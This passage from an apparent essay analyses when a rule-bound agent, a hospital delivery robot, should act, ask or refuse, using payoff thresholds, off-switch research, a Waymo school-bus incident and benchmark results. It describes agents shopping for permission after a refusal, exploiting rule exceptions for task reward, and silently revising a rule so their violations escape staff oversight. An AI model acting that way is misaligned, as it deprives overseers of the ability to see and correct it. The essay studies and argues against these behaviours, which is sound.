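The least-violating plan is useful only if the courier should break a rule at all. Suppose staff have not yet confirmed Rule A, so taking the corridor route could be an ordinary delivery or a serious violation. The courier can take the route, ask someone, or refuse. It does not consider the lobby, because the hospital gave it Rule B directly.

### What each response is worth

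Let p be the probability that Rule A, as the courier learned it, is what staff meant. The payoffs are invented, like the earlier ones. Finishing the task permissibly is worth 10, refusing is worth 0, breaking a rule that staff meant is worth −100, and asking subtracts 1 from the payoff. For now, the person always answers correctly, and forbids the delivery if staff meant the rule.

| Response | Payoff if Rule A is right | Payoff if Rule A is wrong | Expected payoff |
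|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver without asking | −100 | 10 | 10 − 110p |
| Ask, then follow the answer | −1 | 9 | 9 − 10p |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delivering without asking is better than asking when 10 − 110p > 9 − 10p, which means p < 0.01. Asking is better than refusing when 9 − 10p > 0, which means p < 0.90. The courier should therefore deliver without asking when p is below 0.01, ask when p is between 0.01 and 0.90, and refuse when p is above 0.90.

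If someone who knows the new building requested the delivery, p is 0.64. Asking is then worth 2.6 and delivering without asking is worth −60.4, so the courier should ask. If the requester didn't know that the wash station was missing, p stays at 0.90, and asking and refusing are equally good. A colleague's judgment that the corridor is safe lowers p to 0.17, but the courier is still far too uncertain to deliver without permission.

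The other two responses affect the calculation indirectly. Evidence for revising Rule A changes p, and if the courier delivers, it follows the least-violating plan.

If a delivery is worth B, a violation is worth −C and a question is worth −k, the thresholds are k/C and 1 − k/B. Raising C lowers the first threshold but does not change the second. If nobody is available to ask, the courier should deliver rather than refuse only if p is below 10/110, or about 0.09.

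*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings and used two thresholds in the same way. LookOut read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and drafted an entry if it was high. Users could set the payoffs or the thresholds. Horvitz also let the payoffs depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone who is concentrating, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

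*PACT* (2026) applies a similar calculation to robots that help with household-style tasks. In one version, the robot asks a question whenever its estimated probability that it should ask exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. With the courier's payoffs, this ratio is 1/100, the same as the lower threshold.

### When the person answers wrongly

If the person wrongly permits a real violation 4% of the time, the value of asking falls by 0.04 × 100 × p = 4p, to 9 − 14p. The upper threshold then falls from 0.90 to 9/14, or about 0.64. The courier's belief before rounding is also 9/14, so asking is now worth no more than refusing.

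The opposite mistake matters much less. If the person wrongly forbade a permissible delivery 4% of the time, the value of asking would fall by only about 0.14, because each mistake would lose the hospital a delivery worth 10, whereas a violation carries a penalty of 100.

If the courier checks every permission with a second person who makes mistakes independently, both will wrongly permit a violation only 0.16% of the time. This restores most of the value of asking, bringing it back to about 2.1. The check doesn't help if the second person just trusts the first.

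According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an analysis of robots that can let a human overrule them, a robot benefits from deferring if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is good at choosing what achieves it. Human error therefore weakens the robot's reason to defer. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool has little reason to defer to its passenger, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If the human makes mistakes, deferring makes sense only if the robot is uncertain.

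On January 12, 2026, a remote worker gave a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped for a school bus and asked the worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says that Waymo had already recalled its vehicles the previous month, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes. A vehicle can therefore stop and ask, as it should, and still break the rule, though this incident alone can't establish how often remote workers make this mistake.

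An agent can also misunderstand a correct answer. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested vision-language models on diagnosing why a simulated robot arm had failed. When a scripted human described the cause in everyday words instead of the terms in the model's list, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. Accuracy fell sharply for two of the four models tested this way and barely changed for the other two.

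### Do current systems respond to the costs?

In Pathak and Krishna's main experiment, a robot that has failed can act on its own diagnosis or ask a human first. A repair carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if it is wrong, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The human's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 0.588 chance of being right. This threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

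None of the six models adjusted its behaviour to these penalties. One asked in every episode, whatever the penalty for asking, and another asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes, even when the penalty was low. A third model received the threshold as an explicit rule but always reported 100% confidence, so it seldom asked. All six are small, open models, and larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on a model's own confidence.

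*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests larger models on whether they act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. It has 156 short scenarios, many in pairs meant to differ in one respect. For instance, an agent cleaning up a folder might move a file to the trash, where the user can restore it, or delete it permanently. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the ten models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Higher stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These effects are approximate because about half of the pairs for stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

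All ten models chose to ask the user less often when they had to carry out a task than when they judged somebody else's proposal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but when it had tools to act in the same scenarios, it ended only 4.2% of its attempts with a question to the user. Pochampally cannot say why, because the settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action and whether the instructions mentioned permission.

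Explicit rules helped a great deal, with the three models tested choosing correctly in 97% to 100% of cases when a written policy determined the right choice. A hospital should therefore tell a language-model agent in writing when to ask, instead of expecting it to infer this. The benchmark gives little evidence about refusal, because the human annotators considered it the right response in only one scenario.

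### What the payoffs leave out

The model treats an irreversible violation as just a large penalty. Suppose the courier faces 1,000 deliveries with p at 0.005. It would make all of them without asking, and would break the rule about five times when staff meant it to apply. Under the model this is the right choice, because five violations carry a smaller total penalty than 1,000 questions. If each violation could infect a patient, the hospital might reject that tradeoff no matter how many questions it avoided, and should make the rule hard instead of raising the penalty above 100.

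Irreversible steps also make timing important. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the decision to hand over control as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent chooses when to stop gathering evidence. An agent that waits may learn whether it needs help, but it may also take an irreversible step in the meantime. The courier's first move, into the ward, is irreversible, so the courier should ask before it leaves the dock.

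The payoffs also add together gains and losses that fall on different people. The nurse who wants the sample delivered benefits, while patients elsewhere risk infection and have no say. The total can make a delivery look worthwhile when those patients would object. A larger penalty for violations doesn't fully solve this, because the courier may still ask the nurse when it should ask someone responsible for protecting the patients.

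Repeated questions change the calculation in both directions. An explanation of what Rule A means can settle many later deliveries. If the same conflict will come up 20 times, a correct answer at p = 0.90 is worth

0.10 × 20 × 10 − 1 = 19,

although the courier would be indifferent about asking for the sake of one delivery. Asking for permission on each trip would cost 20 separate questions, and people who receive the same request every day may start approving it without thinking.

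An agent can also get the answer it wants by asking repeatedly. If the courier asked ten people who each wrongly permitted violations 4% of the time, and acted as soon as one agreed, it would get permission for a violation about 34% of the time. The agent should treat a refusal as final unless it has new information.

Interrupting someone with a question may also be more disruptive on a busy morning than on a quiet night. Pochampally found that one reply may not be enough. A plain "yes" led the agent to act after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 75% of questions that asked for both permission and facts.

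Finally, nobody knows the real payoffs. At p = 0.64, this matters little if the person always answers correctly, because asking is the best response whenever the penalty for a violation is more than about 1.6. With the 4% error rate, whether asking is worthwhile depends on the exact penalty. Asking is worth 1.3 if the penalty is 50, nothing if it is 100, and −2.6 if it is 200. An engineer who can't choose between these penalties should try to reduce the error rate before trying to settle on one.

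### Should an agent ever break a rule it believes is right?

At p = 1, the model tells the courier to refuse, but only because refusing costs less than a violation. Some people would object that an agent should not make this comparison at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. If an agent believes a rule is right, it believes that the people responsible want it to keep the rule in this situation.
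2. Those people made the rule for situations in which breaking it would be useful, since a rule is hardly needed when nobody has a reason to break it.
3. The agent is worse than they are at judging when an exception is justified.
4. The agent can always refuse or ask, and neither breaks a rule.

The agent should therefore never break such a rule on its own judgement. A person with authority can still suspend the rule, because the first premise then no longer holds for that trip.

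The second premise shows that a rule must sometimes take priority over a task, but not that it must always do so. For example, most people would accept that a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a child. A defender can reply that the rule should include such exceptions, but its writers can include only those they foresee. Halder and colleagues note that listing every possible combination of conflicting requirements is cumbersome and often intractable.

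The third premise is the strongest part of the argument. An agent that earns rewards for completing tasks has a reason to find exceptions, and the hospital cannot easily check reasoning it never sees. The premise is weaker when the agent has better information than the people responsible, as the Waymo car may have had at the school bus. However, better information about the situation does not give an agent better judgement about what people would accept.

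The fourth premise is sometimes false, and the opposing argument starts from that point:

1. In some situations, every option breaks a rule that the agent believes is right, and stopping is one of the options.
2. The agent has to take one of them, because doing nothing also counts as an option.
3. A ban on breaking rules forbids all of them equally, so it cannot guide the choice.
4. The agent should therefore compare the violations and choose the least bad one.

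This argument is sound when its first premise is true, but that is the case in fewer situations than one might expect. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the example of a badly parked vehicle beside a solid double line, where a car that stops behind the vehicle breaks neither of the conflicting rules. The premise is true for the mine pump when high water and methane occur together.

An agent can also avoid some of these situations by planning ahead, for instance by never entering a state from which it cannot stop safely. If it ends up in one anyway, the absolute rule needs an exception. The exception applies only when the agent has no option that keeps every rule. The courier has such an option at the dock, so the mine pump example does not justify using the corridor.

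Together, the two arguments support a policy in which the agent chooses an option that keeps every rule it believes is right, and carries out the least-violating plan only if no such option exists.

This policy still leads to a troubling result when the permitted option causes severe harm that no rule covers. Suppose a patient will die unless the laboratory receives the sample within an hour, and nobody answers the courier's question. If refusing has a payoff of −D instead of 0, delivering is the better choice in the payoff model even at p = 1 once D is greater than 100, but under the combined policy the courier stays at the dock.

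The hospital should decide in advance which rules may be broken in an emergency and who can declare one. If it hasn't, it is better for a courier that can't verify an emergency to refuse, because otherwise anyone could get it into the corridor by claiming that a patient was dying. But with this policy, a real patient may die because nobody foresaw the case.

### Which response the circumstances favour

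| Circumstance | Response it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule that the agent believes is right | Refuse, or ask for help that keeps the rule | Nobody may suspend the rule for the sake of the task |
| Doubtful rule and a reachable human | Ask what the rule means, then revise it if the answer supports this | One answer can settle many later tasks |
| Doubtful rule and nobody reachable | Refuse and report the conflict, unless the rule is almost certainly wrong | The agent cannot correct its own mistake |
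| Rule believed right, not hard, and a reachable human | Ask for permission, and propose the least-violating plan | The person can judge whether the task justifies the violation |
| Stopping is dangerous | Go to a safe stopping place, or carry out the least-violating plan if there is none | The agent has no time to wait for an answer |
| Violation is cheap and reversible | Ask for a standing permission, then use the least-violating plan | Asking each time may cost more than the violation |

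When several of these circumstances occur together, danger in stopping comes first, because the other responses work only if the agent can wait. In the payoff model, if nobody is reachable and stopping has a payoff of −20, the courier should deliver if p is below 30/110, or about 0.27, instead of 0.09. Reversibility also raises the threshold for acting. If a violation has a payoff of only −5 because a cleaner can easily undo it, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Neither calculation applies to a hard rule.

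German law requires a combination of responses from driverless cars in approved operating areas. As the Library of Congress (2021) summarises it, a car must enter a minimal risk state if it could continue "only by violating road traffic law". Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, lists what happens next:

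1. The stopped car proposes possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor and sends data for judging the situation.
2. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre.
3. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must return to, or remain in, a minimal risk state.
4. If the radio connection fails, the car must also enter a minimal risk state.

So the car refuses first, then asks, and also has some protection against a wrong answer. If it cannot avoid harm, it must weigh the possible harms and give human life the highest priority, which resembles a least-violating plan. Nothing in the list lets the car revise a traffic rule. The law shows that engineers and regulators can specify several responses together, but there is little experience of how well they work, because manufacturers had not introduced such cars in significant numbers by May 2026.

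### Why the courier should ask before it revises

The courier may compute a least-violating plan before asking, because the plan is only a proposal until somebody approves it. Revising the rule before asking is different, because it removes the signs that the task was blocked. If the courier replaces Rule A with the food rule and searches again, it finds the route D, I, K1, K2, L. The search returns no blocking core, the plan's violation cost is zero, and a shield built from the revised rule permits every move, so the delivery record shows no broken rules.

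Staff would have no reason to look at that record, even if Rule A was what they meant. They could discover the mistake only from its effects, such as an infection on a ward served by the corridor. By then the courier might have made many more deliveries under the wrong rule. If the courier had asked first, staff would have seen the original rule, the conflict and the proposed change together, and could have rejected the change while the courier was still at the dock.

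Revising first also makes the courier ignore its remaining uncertainty. When the chance p that staff meant Rule A is 0.17, the food rule is probably right, but delivering without asking still has an expected payoff of about −8. Once the courier adopts the food rule, its planner sets p to 0 and calculates a payoff of 10 for the same delivery, even though the evidence hasn't changed.
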